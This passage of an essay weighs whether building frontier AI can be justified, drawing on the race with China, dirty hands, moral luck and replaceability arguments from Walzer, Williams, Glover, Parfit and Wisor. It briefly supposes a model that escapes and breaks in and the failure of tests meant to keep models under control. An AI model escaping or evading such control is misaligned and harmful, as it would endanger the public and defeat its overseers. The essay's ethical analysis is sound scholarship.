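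So the record supports the critics fairly well on OpenAI, but less clearly on the companies that came after it. It also suggests that a company founded to be careful won't necessarily stay careful. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that the founding principles of OpenAI and Anthropic are giving way to an arms race for market share.

### The argument about China

Developers who would gladly slow down alongside their American rivals often say that they cannot for fear of China. The best argument for this view is that AI could give a dictatorship a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to take control of everyone else. The dictatorship could then make its rule worldwide and permanent. If democracies stopped building AI, most of the risk of extinction would remain, because China could carry on. Stopping would also add a risk of permanent tyranny.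 The US government could stop all American companies at once, but no government has authority over both the United States and China.

A large lead could also make the leader safer. In an essay about where American and Chinese AI might stand in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only by stopping China from evading export controls on chips and from copying American models by training on their answers. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument, because in it a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

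niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, estimated the outcomes with a simulation that drew the uncertain quantities at random many times. To niplav's surprise, racing came out better than not racing. Campaigning for an international project instead was worthwhile if it had a 20% chance of success. Results like these depend heavily on the numbers that go in, but they do show that someone can take the danger of AI seriously and still favour a race.

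Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a bad choice even for a country that cares only about itself. For the sake of argument, they accept most of what supporters of racing believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly which country controls it, and that a rival is racing or likely to.

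They point out that alignment would remove only one of the dangers. A country could align its AI perfectly and still misuse it, or provoke an attack from a rival that feared domination. People could also gradually hand over power to well-behaved systems until nobody was in control. Preventing these things takes laws, treaties and institutional changes, which better AI cannot speed up much.

Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. If a country develops AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of this research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, which is of little use if the country will not stop when a model fails.

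Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think winning the race is worth less than it seems. A decisive advantage may require a very long lead, and AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. A rival about to lose might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

They show the effect of these arguments by changing the payoffs in a simple game between two countries. The table gives one country's payoffs.

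| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Only it races | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the extra dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After reducing the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. The bottom row is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one in three. The two philosophers say that only the order of their numbers matters, so that threshold is only illustrative.

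In the first three rows, racing is at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, so the tables support restraint only if the gains from cooperation are real. Even in the last row, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what such a country should do, but they reply that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes the rival more likely to do so. They also note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. In that case, the payoff when both race could fall below zero, and holding back would be better even if the rival were sure to race.

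This answer works better for countries than for companies. In 2025 one could argue that no international race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American companies that race because they fear China may prompt it to start racing. But in 2026 Anthropic had no such reason to doubt that OpenAI was racing.

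The best defence of a lead over China is only a weak argument for speed, because a country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. Amodei's proposals do this partly by asking Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China. Stan (2026) reports the response in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity, so chip controls that doubled both would make nobody safer. Real chip controls could still be worthwhile if they lengthened the lead more than they worsened relations.

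Even a lead spent entirely on safety may be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and he would then go as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland, a firm critic of Amodei, thus accepts that fear of China could justify building, but the two disagree about whether anyone has yet tried hard enough to avoid it.

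Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that ordinary safety measures are too small a burden to decide the race, so fear of China is a poor reason to skip them. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, also from the blog, objects to people who dismiss alignment because they see AI as just another technology but still insist that the race is vital. If AI is so powerful that a short lead would be decisive, losing control of it would be a disaster.

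Even if the China argument succeeds, it does not justify every company that relies on it. It is a reason for democracies to have a company at or near the frontier, and several American companies were already there by 2026. Another company would need to show that it lengthened the American lead or used it better, and that this outweighed the extra pressure it put on the others.

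## The case that building can be justified and still be a wrong to answer for

Someone can believe both that a careful developer lowers the total risk and that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without asking them. These beliefs seem to lead to opposite conclusions about whether to build. Some philosophers think an act can be the best available choice and still wrong the people it affects. On that view, a developer could be justified in building and still be guilty of wronging the people it puts at risk.

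### Dirty hands

The American political theorist Michael Walzer named this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In *Political Action* (1973), Walzer imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war and goes to the colony to negotiate. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings there, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings.

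Walzer thinks the politician does the right thing and is still guilty of a moral wrong, as well as feeling guilty. He explains the difference between being guilty and feeling guilty with a firing squad. Officers sometimes load a few rifles with blanks so that no soldier knows whether he killed the prisoner. If the execution is just, the blanks are a kindness because they spare innocent soldiers a painful feeling. But a soldier who thought the prisoner innocent, and took part for some overriding reason, could not honestly take comfort from the blanks.

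In Walzer's milder case, a candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a corrupt party boss. His supporters hope he will make the deal, and they want him to be the one who makes it because he has scruples about it. People sometimes say, similarly, that if anyone is going to build AI, it should be someone who is frightened of it. In *Politics and Moral Character*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams points out that some correct political decisions are still very disagreeable, which raises the question of what sort of person should make them. Choosing someone with scruples protects the public only if those scruples sometimes lead that person to refuse.

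A justified act normally needs no excuse, but Walzer finds both a justification and an excuse in Hamlet's line "I must be cruel only to be kind". Hamlet excuses his cruelty by saying that he must, and justifies it by the kindness he expects it to bring, but he has still been cruel.

### What a justified act leaves behind

Williams argued in 1965 that moral duties can conflict without either disappearing. Suppose a surgeon has promised to be at her daughter's wedding, and a patient needs an operation that day that only she can perform. She ought to operate, but she still made the promise, so she owes her daughter an apology as well as an explanation. Philosophers call what she still owes a moral remainder.

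This can look contradictory. If the surgeon ought to operate and ought to attend the wedding, it seems that she ought to do both, but she can't, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Williams avoided the contradiction by denying that two separate duties combine into a duty to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, considers this too crude and would let duties combine only when a person can fulfil them together.

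The idea of dirty hands is harder to defend, because Walzer calls a single act both right and wrong. The philosopher Kai Nielsen dismissed this as "a conceptual confusion", as C. A. J. Coady reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. Nielsen thought the politician should choose the lesser evil and might then feel guilty without being guilty. According to Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, most analytic philosophers reacted similarly. Walzer recalls that some lecturers set his essay for first-year students as an example of incoherence.

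Defenders reply that people judge acts to decide what to do, but also to describe what somebody did to somebody else. It can be true both that the politician should have ordered the torture and that he wronged the prisoner. Michael Stocker, one of these defenders, argues that people often make moral judgements that do not guide action.

Fives (2024) objects that Williams still has to explain why people should regret not acting on a reason that a stronger reason has defeated. Someone who turns down a good job for a better one has nothing to feel guilty about. The best answer is probably that the defeated reason was somebody else's claim. The prisoner had a claim not to be tortured, and he kept it even though other people's lives were at stake.

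Even if the critics are right that a justified act leaves no guilt, a developer could still owe something for it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into a stranger's cabin and burning the furniture. Hardly anyone would say she should have frozen, but most people think she should pay for the furniture. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, cites W. D. Ross for the view that overriding one duty to fulfill another may leave a further duty to make up for it.

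### Supreme emergency

Walzer later made the exception much narrower. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that Britain was justified in bombing German cities early in the Second World War, although this meant deliberately killing thousands of civilians, because a Nazi victory was likely and would have been a catastrophe. He called this a supreme emergency. On his account, the emergency seems to have ended around the end of 1941, and he thought the later bombing of cities was simply immoral. In 2004 he wrote that leaders may dirty their hands only when their community faces "communal death".

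AI developers can claim that the stakes are at least as high as those Britain faced when it bombed German cities, since a careless rival might build superintelligence first. But a developer that builds superintelligence may cause the disaster it is trying to prevent, while the bombing did not risk destroying Britain. The developer also adds to the emergency, because rivals can cite its progress as a reason to hurry. Walzer wrote that a government may not gamble with its people's survival while it has any way, even an immoral one, to avoid or lessen the danger. By that principle, a developer may build only if building actually reduces the risk.

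The wrong is also of a different kind, because a developer does not intend to harm anyone. Jennifer Rubenstein proposed the term "spattered hands" for aid agencies when armed groups exploit their food and medicine. Coady agrees that these agencies do not have dirty hands, since they do not intentionally do harm themselves. Rubenstein's term might suit a developer whose customers misuse a model despite its safeguards. It suits a developer less well if the fear is that the system itself will kill people, because then the deaths would result from the company's choice without anyone else's wrongdoing.

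### Anthropic's statement about a wiser civilization

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its model Claude to have and which it uses in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith call the decision to develop a dangerous technology "a calculated bet". In a passage on Claude's welfare, they write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI "quite differently", with more caution and less commercial pressure. They say that competition, lack of time and immature science limit how well Anthropic can do right by Claude and the rest of the world, but add, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

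Like Hamlet's line, the passage combines an excuse (the "nonideal environment") with a justification (the bet that taking part is better than abstaining). Few companies write anything so frank about their own business. But people can take full responsibility for something they believe was entirely right, so taking responsibility falls short of admitting to dirty hands. Askell and Carlsmith go on to apologise, but to Claude rather than the public. The apology applies only if Claude can be harmed and Anthropic is adding to the harm "unnecessarily", whereas Walzer's politician would have to answer for the necessary harm too.

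They also describe the environment as something Anthropic has to cope with, although Anthropic is one of the companies whose competition creates it.

### A company in a politician's place

Walzer thought that politicians face this problem more than other people, partly because they claim to act for everyone while also serving themselves. They take chances that endanger the public, and Walzer writes of the politician that politics "is his adventure. It is not always ours." The leaders of frontier AI companies are more like this politician than like ordinary businesspeople. They say they are acting for humanity, and they stand to gain great wealth and power if they succeed.

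But AI developers do not hold public office. Some philosophers, including David Archard and Martin Hollis, argue that democratic citizens authorise their leaders and therefore share their dirty hands. Coady doubts that the authority extends that far, since hiring a debt collector does not authorise him to torture debtors. An AI company has an even weaker claim to public authorisation. The ministers who tolerated the danger at Canvey Island answered to Parliament, but no electorate chose the head of Anthropic or can dismiss him.

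A company might say that the stakes give it permission to build, even though it holds no public office. Walzer accepts that private people can get dirty hands, and it would be strange if only a minister could break a rule to prevent a massacre. But every company can then claim the same permission, including the ones that the careful developer joined the race to restrain. Walzer was suspicious when terrorists claimed to have no alternative, and wrote that their last resort was "not last in an actual series of actions". Coady complains that Walzer was not as suspicious of governments. It would be just as fair to ask a developer what else it tried before it began to build.

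Victor Tadros defends joining a war one knows to be unjust in order to make the army fight with more restraint, which is close to the developers' plan. Coady replies that a single soldier could hardly do enough good to make up for the wrongs he would have to commit or condone. A leading AI company has far more influence over its rivals than a recruit has over an army, so Coady's reply is weaker against Anthropic than against a small newcomer.

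Walzer also thinks that people probably have a right to avoid positions that might require them to do terrible things. The founders of AI companies chose their positions, as his politicians did, so they cannot complain that they were trapped. A private company can have dirty hands in Walzer's sense, but it has no authority to decide for the public that the risk is worth taking. At most, it may act until people with that authority are ready to decide, and it ought to help them decide.

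### What a developer would owe

Nick and de Wijze note that critics of dirty hands fear the idea gives bad people a convenient excuse. Walzer saw a similar danger in the sociologist Max Weber's picture of the political leader who does terrible things for good ends and suffers for them inwardly. Nobody else can tell how much he suffers, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". An AI executive who talks with anguish about extinction and then trains a stronger model invites the same suspicion. Walzer preferred the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill for their cause and accept execution for it, because he wanted a definite wrong to carry a definite penalty. A developer that claims to be justified should likewise accept obligations that other people can check.

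The developer would have to be candid about the risk, since people cannot consent to a danger, object to it or prepare for it if they do not know about it. Walzer's politician can also show his goodness only by admitting that his hands are dirty, while a worse politician "would pretend that they were clean". The developer would publish its own estimate of the risk, with its reasons, and announce when the estimate went up. It would tell customers, investors and lawmakers the same things it told its staff.

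A developer that pleads necessity must also try to change the conditions that force it to build. Coady describes a leader who inherits an unjust war and must keep fighting for a time because immediate withdrawal would leave innocent people worse off. She must work to end the war and change the policies that led to it, and without that effort her plea of necessity "should ring hollow". If competition forces a developer to build, it should support limits that bind all competitors, because voluntary promises would leave most of the pressure in place. It may oppose a rule that would make people less safe, but not one that would merely cost it money, because it would then be racing for revenue.

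A permission that depends on an emergency ends when the emergency does, as Britain's permission to bomb cities did. So a developer should say in advance what would make it stop, because by the time it reaches that point it will have investors and a lead to lose, and one more model will seem like a small step. It might name a failed test of its ability to control its models, evidence that its presence was speeding up rivals more than its care was protecting anyone, or an agreement that stopped the other developers. Outsiders should also be able to tell when such a condition has been met, which they could not do if the test were whether the company still believed in its own strategy.

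A moral remainder calls for redress because benefits to other people do not cancel a victim's claim. Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may still have a "duty to make reparations". A developer could accept legal liability for limited harms, such as a break-in by an escaped model, without requiring victims to prove negligence, and could carry enough insurance to pay them. A court or legislature should set the amount, so that the developer does not decide what it owes.

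No company could compensate people for the risk of extinction, even in advance. Jones valued a year of an American's life at about $250,000. At that value, a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of $100,000 for someone with 40 years left, or $34 trillion across the roughly 340 million people in the United States. That is more than the $30 trillion market that Anthropic described to investors. A developer could make up for part of this loss by sharing its gains widely and giving the people it endangers a say, and the part it cannot make up for is a reason to reduce the risk.

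### If the gamble succeeds

Suppose a developer builds superintelligence, nobody dies and most diseases disappear. Many people would conclude that the developer was right to build it. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how we should treat moral luck, the philosophical term for cases where people judge someone for something that was partly a matter of chance. Williams and Thomas Nagel started the modern debate about it in 1976.

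Williams imagines a painter, Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent. Only success could justify his choice, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* notes that Williams is discussing whether the choice was rational, not moral. *Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang 2018) explains that the kind of failure also matters. Gauguin was wrong if he reaches Tahiti and paints badly, but if his ship sinks on the way, he never learns whether he was right.

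By the same reasoning, a good outcome alone would not justify a developer's decision to build. If the developer had explained beforehand how its methods would keep a superintelligence under control, and those methods worked for the reasons it gave, it would have something like Gauguin's justification. If alignment proved so easy that even the most careless company would have managed it, the developer would merely have been lucky.

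Even if Gauguin succeeds as a painter, he cannot justify himself to his family, and Williams insists that they may go on complaining. Lang adds that a lack of regret may be a poor guide to whether a decision was justified. The founders of a successful AI company would have immense wealth and honour, so they would be unlikely to feel regret whatever they had done.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel argues that results affect how people should judge an act, although he finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that people aren't to blame for what they can't control. A parent who forgets a baby in a running bath has done something awful if the baby drowns, but has only been careless if it survives. However, Nagel thinks that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". He also gives the example of Neville Chamberlain, who signed the Munich agreement with Hitler in 1938. If Hitler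 had died soon after occupying the Sudetenland, the agreement would not have become a great moral disaster, but Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs. Similarly, a developer that risked people's lives without asking them would still have done so even if everyone survived.

A safe launch would also be weak evidence of how large the risk had been. Someone who had thought the risk equally likely to be 1% or 20% should still see about a 45% chance that it was 20%. And nobody would be alive to condemn a launch that caused extinction, so people will only ever look back on launches that humanity survived.

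Walzer writes that "history has no powers of absolution", though he allows that victims might forgive a wrong once they see the good that came of it. A developer whose gamble succeeded could ask the people it endangered for forgiveness, and they would be entitled to refuse.

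## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

A developer asking for forgiveness would probably add that someone else would have built superintelligence anyway. Most defences of building depend on this thought, often called the replaceability argument. It combines two claims. One is that the outcome would be the same whoever built it, and the other is that another developer would make the outcome worse. Similarly, a prison guard might say that the prisoners will get the same beating whoever is on duty, or that the man who wants his job would beat them harder. If only the prisoners' fate matters, the first claim excuses a guard who is as brutal as any other, but the second helps a guard only if he is gentler than his replacement.

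Philosophers writing about the arms trade call the first kind of reasoning the inconsequence argument. The second is the worse-actor argument. AI developers use both, but evidence for one often does not support the other.

### Glover's scientist and Williams's chemist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research. His defence goes like this:

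1. If he refuses the job, somebody equally capable will take it.
2. The research will therefore go ahead in the same way whether he refuses or not.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
4. So he does nothing wrong by taking the job.

Glover sees that the argument that someone else would do it anyway could excuse a great deal, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or as a torturer for the South African police. Few people would take the argument seriously in those cases, but he thinks that anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he does, will find it hard to refute.

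In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams (1973) imagines George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, whose wife's job is straining the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. When George says he opposes such work, the older man replies with both arguments, that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses and that the post will go to a contemporary with no scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously. The older man is making the offer partly because that zeal alarms him.

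A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, and Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. He rejects the assumption that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he calls negative responsibility. On the utilitarian view, George must take the job because the other chemist would pursue the work with more zeal, so another man's project determines what George must do with his life. Even if opposing these weapons is central to George's life, he would have to treat that commitment as one satisfaction among many, and drop it whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams calls this demand on George "an attack on his integrity".

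Williams thinks integrity can be outweighed. In his companion case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but will free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right, though not obviously so, that Jim should shoot. He suggests it may matter that the people Jim can save are standing in front of him, whereas the future victims of George's laboratory are hypothetical.

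Glover replies that people who insist on keeping their hands clean usually leave others to suffer the consequences. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel is pulling a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover would admire a man who could not bring himself to shoot the captive, even while thinking the decision mistaken. He would think much less of a man who explained that he had read an article by Williams and had to preserve his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die.

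Integrity does not settle much about AI, because it depends on what a person is committed to. George opposed the weapons themselves, but someone whose deepest aim is to make AI less dangerous might serve that aim by working where dangerous AI is built. Friedrich Engels similarly worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to pay for Marx's research. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving. So integrity might have required Coxon to resign and Hubinger to stay at the same company, and it doesn't help outsiders decide whether that company should exist.

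### When the harm would happen anyway

In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, made a pure inconsequence argument: he called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point" because Hong Kong could have bought it from the United States. James Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses a variation on Jim's case that tests this kind of argument. The soldier now means to kill just one villager, and if Jim does the killing instead, the soldier will give him some jelly beans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, but it would surely be wrong for Jim to kill him.

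Jim would be killing a man on purpose, whereas most arms dealers merely foresee what their customers will do. AI developers do not intend anyone's death either, so the case does not directly show that they act wrongly. It does suggest that "he would have died anyway" justifies an act only alongside a better reason than jelly beans, and a company whose only other reason was its own profits would not have one.

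The argument also relies on a factual claim that is hard to establish. Christensen points out that customers do not usually choose a supplier unless it offers something the others don't. If Britain sells weapons to Bahrain more cheaply than America would, for example, Bahrain can spend the savings on more weapons, so the sale makes a difference. To show that its sale makes no difference, a seller would need to know how much the other suppliers could have delivered, when, and at what price. Christensen thinks it should presume that the sale will do harm until it has checked. An AI developer would similarly need to know that someone else would have built an equally capable system at about the same time, which is awkward to claim while telling investors that its models are better than everyone else's.

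A deeper difference between George and an AI company is that the laboratory has only one vacancy, so George keeps the keener chemist out by filling it. The AI industry has no fixed number of places, and OpenAI kept operating after Anthropic was founded. In *The moral problem of worse actors*, Wisor (2014) limits his discussion to harmful acts that only one party can perform at a time. He sets aside cases where the harm adds up, such as a war zone in which each extra arms dealer supplies weapons to more people.

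Chips, researchers and investors' money are scarce, so a new developer leaves less for its rivals. But more demand for chips leads manufacturers to build more factories, and high salaries draw more people into the field. A new AI company therefore partly replaces others and partly adds to the total amount of AI development, and neither argument, as it stands, applies to the added part.

The addition might be too small for anyone to notice, but Glover has a good argument that this doesn't excuse it. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The bandits later begin to have moral doubts, so on their next raid, when every villager has a bowl of a hundred beans, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but he has still eaten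 a full lunch and the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, and he calls this rule the principle of divisibility.

Time to prepare for superintelligence could be lost in the same way. If ten companies together bring superintelligence forward by five years, an equal share is six months each, even though nobody could detect any one company's contribution. Six months matters if Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

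Glover contrasts the beans with elections, which have a sharp line between winning and losing, and where most single votes change nothing. The race to reach superintelligence first is more like an election. A developer that finishes fourth may turn out to have had no effect on who won. But nobody knows the result beforehand, and the closer the contest, the more reason each voter has to think their vote could matter. Developers that are tied for the lead therefore can't assume they have no effect on the outcome.

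### Harming people as a group

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when several people cause it and it would have happened even if any one of them had not acted. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, even though they killed him.

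Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, in such cases, an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On his account, the people responsible are the smallest group such that the victim would have escaped harm if they had all acted differently. The group must be the smallest because bystanders could otherwise be included.

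If five companies each built a superintelligence and everyone died as a result, any of the five could have said that the other four were enough to cause the deaths. But everyone would have lived if all five had refrained, so on Parfit's account they killed everyone together and each acted wrongly. His account applies better to AI companies than to the weapons scientist, because the rivals an AI company points to are all building too, while the candidate who loses the weapons job builds nothing.

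Another of Parfit's cases might excuse a careful developer. Someone has tricked a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A third person can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thinks the third person may do it. This person would not have acted if the poisoner had not, so the poisoner alone is responsible for the death. By analogy, a developer that builds only because others are building, and does enough good by it, might fall outside the guilty group.

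That defence depends on what the developer would have done if nobody else had been building. Christensen distinguishes conditional arms sellers, who sell only when they expect the sale to make no difference, from unconditional ones, who would sell regardless. Both give the same excuse, so an observer can tell them apart only by how they behave when that excuse isn't available. A developer that kept going at full speed despite a comfortable lead would show that its rivals were never its reason for building.

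Christensen also argues that arms sales do a kind of harm that another seller would not have done in the same way. People facing British tear gas may reasonably conclude that Britain does not care what happens to them, and this insult adds to the harm of the gas. It can hurt even if they have misread the seller's motives, although an explanation or apology may help. Someone who learns that a company is knowingly running a 10% risk of killing her, and intends to continue, might feel much the same. This harm is small compared with extinction, but the inconsequence argument works only if the extra harm is zero.

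### Why a replacement is rarely exact

Replaceability reduces the credit for good work as well as the blame for bad. MacAskill describes Sophie, a doctor who would save ten lives a week in a job with a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient who would save nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher at a frontier company. If Hubinger left Anthropic, it would presumably appoint somebody else who worried about alignment. The value of his staying is therefore the difference between what he and his replacement would achieve in the job, plus the value of whatever the replacement would do elsewhere if he stayed.

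MacAskill then applies the subtraction to harmful work. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give away most of her salary. Somebody else would have taken the job and caused at least as many carbon emissions, so nobody is worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. If the world's poorest people understood the facts, he writes, every one of them would ask her to take the job. A careful developer could give a similar answer to people who complain that it never asked them. If its presence lowers everyone's chance of dying, and other developers will not stop, those people would have good reason to ask it to build.

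MacAskill relies most on the case of Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler did good partly by deliberately making munitions less efficiently than his replacement would have. This makes him a poor model for an AI company that wants to lead, because a developer following Anthropic's strategy has to be at least as good as its rivals at making powerful models, so all the good it does must come from taking greater care.

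Replacements also often differ from the people they replace in ways that favour refusing the job. Employers try to hire the best candidate, so the next one is usually a little worse, which is a small gain at a weapons laboratory if its work is harmful. A researcher who declines to make models more capable probably slows the work slightly, or more if few people have the skill. On the other hand, a researcher with scruples may object when a manager wants to ignore a bad test result, while a replacement who had never worried about the danger might say nothing.

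Glover thinks people who argue that someone else would take the job tend to forget what else their refusal would change. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for useful research instead, which the other candidates probably would not have done. If his colleagues respect him, taking the job makes weapons work look more respectable. Refusing on principle makes it look slightly less respectable and leaves him free to campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. He might plan to take the job and work slowly on purpose, but Glover doubts that anyone can lie all day at work without starting to lie elsewhere.

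He admits that these effects are small for most people, though a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a large effect. Coxon was hardly a public figure, and Anthropic could presumably replace him, so his leaving may have slowed the company very little. But his replacement would not have written the posts that so many people read.

### When a worse actor is waiting

Under the worse-actor argument, taking part may be justified even if it does harm. Wisor gives the example of Captain Responsible, who has orders to raid a village and believes the orders are mistaken. If he leads the raid, a handful of people will die. If he refuses, Captain Reckless will lead it and hundreds will die. Wisor thinks Captain Responsible may lead the raid, and perhaps must, if the difference is large enough.

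Wisor reaches this view by rejecting two simpler ones. If George's refusal led to a weapon that killed hundreds of millions of people, it would be absurd to say that this had no bearing on his choice. It would be just as absurd to say that an officer must lead the massacre of a thousand villagers because his deputy would kill the same thousand and also break someone's finger. So being marginally better than one's replacement is not enough. Wisor adds that some acts are so terrible that nobody can have a duty to commit them, however bad the replacement, though committing them may sometimes be permissible. He does not say how large the difference has to be.

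He does say that the argument weakens as it becomes less certain that the worse actor will step in, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let *h* be the harm that the better person would do and *H* the harm that the worse one would do, and let *r* be the chance that the worse one takes over if the better one refuses. Looking only at the expected harm, taking part is better if

*h* < *rH*, or *r* > *h*/*H*.

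Captain Responsible should lead a raid that would kill 5 people if there is more than a 2.5% chance that Captain Reckless would otherwise lead it and kill 200. By the same formula, a developer whose system would carry an 18% risk of catastrophe, when its rival's would carry 20%, should build only if it is more than 90% sure that the rival otherwise would. The formula assumes that if the careful developer builds, the rival won't, just as only one captain can lead the raid. If both companies build, the break-even condition applies instead.

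Wisor's example of a company in this position is Talisman, a Canadian oil firm with a minority stake in a consortium whose revenues helped the Sudanese government fight a civil war. Campaigners pressed Talisman to leave, and it sold its stake to an Indian company that was less open to pressure over human rights. The Canadian government also lost influence in Sudan. Talisman's departure may have left the Sudanese worse off, but this does not show that the company should have gone there in the first place.

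The same is true of AI companies. If Anthropic closed in 2026, many of its researchers would join rivals, its customers would switch to other models, and somebody else would use its computing power. When its founders were deciding whether to start it, they could have stayed out without giving a rival anything except, perhaps, their own labour. So the worse-actor argument is a better reason for an established developer to stay than it was to enter. But the argument is suspiciously convenient, because it gets stronger as the company grows. Instead of racing or closing, a company could also stop training stronger models, sell nothing, and keep its safety researchers.

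Wisor scorns an oil company that signs contracts with one murderous regime after another, each time explaining that some unnamed competitor would be worse. A developer should be able to name the worse actor and say what that actor would do differently. In 2015 Altman named Google, and American companies now often name China. Every developer except the least careful can truthfully point to a worse one, and the least careful developer probably doesn't know that it is the least careful.

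### An argument that makes itself true

Critics object that the replaceability argument is self-fulfilling. Suppose five companies would each gladly stop if the other four did, but each continues because it expects the others to. Each is right about the others, but only because they are all reasoning the same way. The five could end the race together, even though none of them could end it alone.

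OpenAI's history gives the objection some support. When Altman wrote that AI was going to happen anyway, he was thinking of one rival. OpenAI then sped up the field, which helped make his claim much more obviously true.

A belief can be self-fulfilling and still be correct. During a bank run, each depositor withdraws because the others are withdrawing, and a public-spirited customer who leaves her savings in the bank will lose them. Glover makes a similar point about the question "What if everyone did that?" A country that disarms because the world would be better if every country did so may be destroyed. He also reports an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that the question stops being an objection once the act is fully described. If every scientist took a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise have taken, there would be no more weapons than before. So asking what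 would happen if everyone built AI does not refute a developer who says that everyone else is already building it.

Fairness may still count against a developer that carries on after some of its rivals have stopped. Glover doubts that it is unfair to stay at home on election day when one's party will win anyway, since this puts no extra burden on other voters. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on his essay, replies that people who care about fairness object to shirking even when it burdens nobody. The developer's case does not depend on who is right, because carrying on would burden the rivals that had paused by drawing away their customers.

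Leading AI companies, unlike a depositor in a bank run, are also large enough to start the run. Glover describes spirals, in which a small party gains some votes, looks more likely to win, and so gains more. A company that joins a race can start a spiral by persuading the others that they need to hurry. Williams describes a related effect of precedent, in which people tend to believe they may do whatever somebody has already done. He thinks this effect is real, though it usually rests on a confusion. He dismisses it in George's case because nobody is watching George. Many people are watching Anthropic, however, and when a company known for its caution decides that building is acceptable, less cautious companies can cite it.

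Even so, each developer is responsible for its own choices. If the captain told Jim that his refusal left no alternative but to shoot all twenty captives, Williams writes, he would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Likewise, OpenAI would be responsible for what it built even if Anthropic had provoked it. But a company that says this about its rivals has to accept it about itself, so it cannot claim that they leave it no choice.

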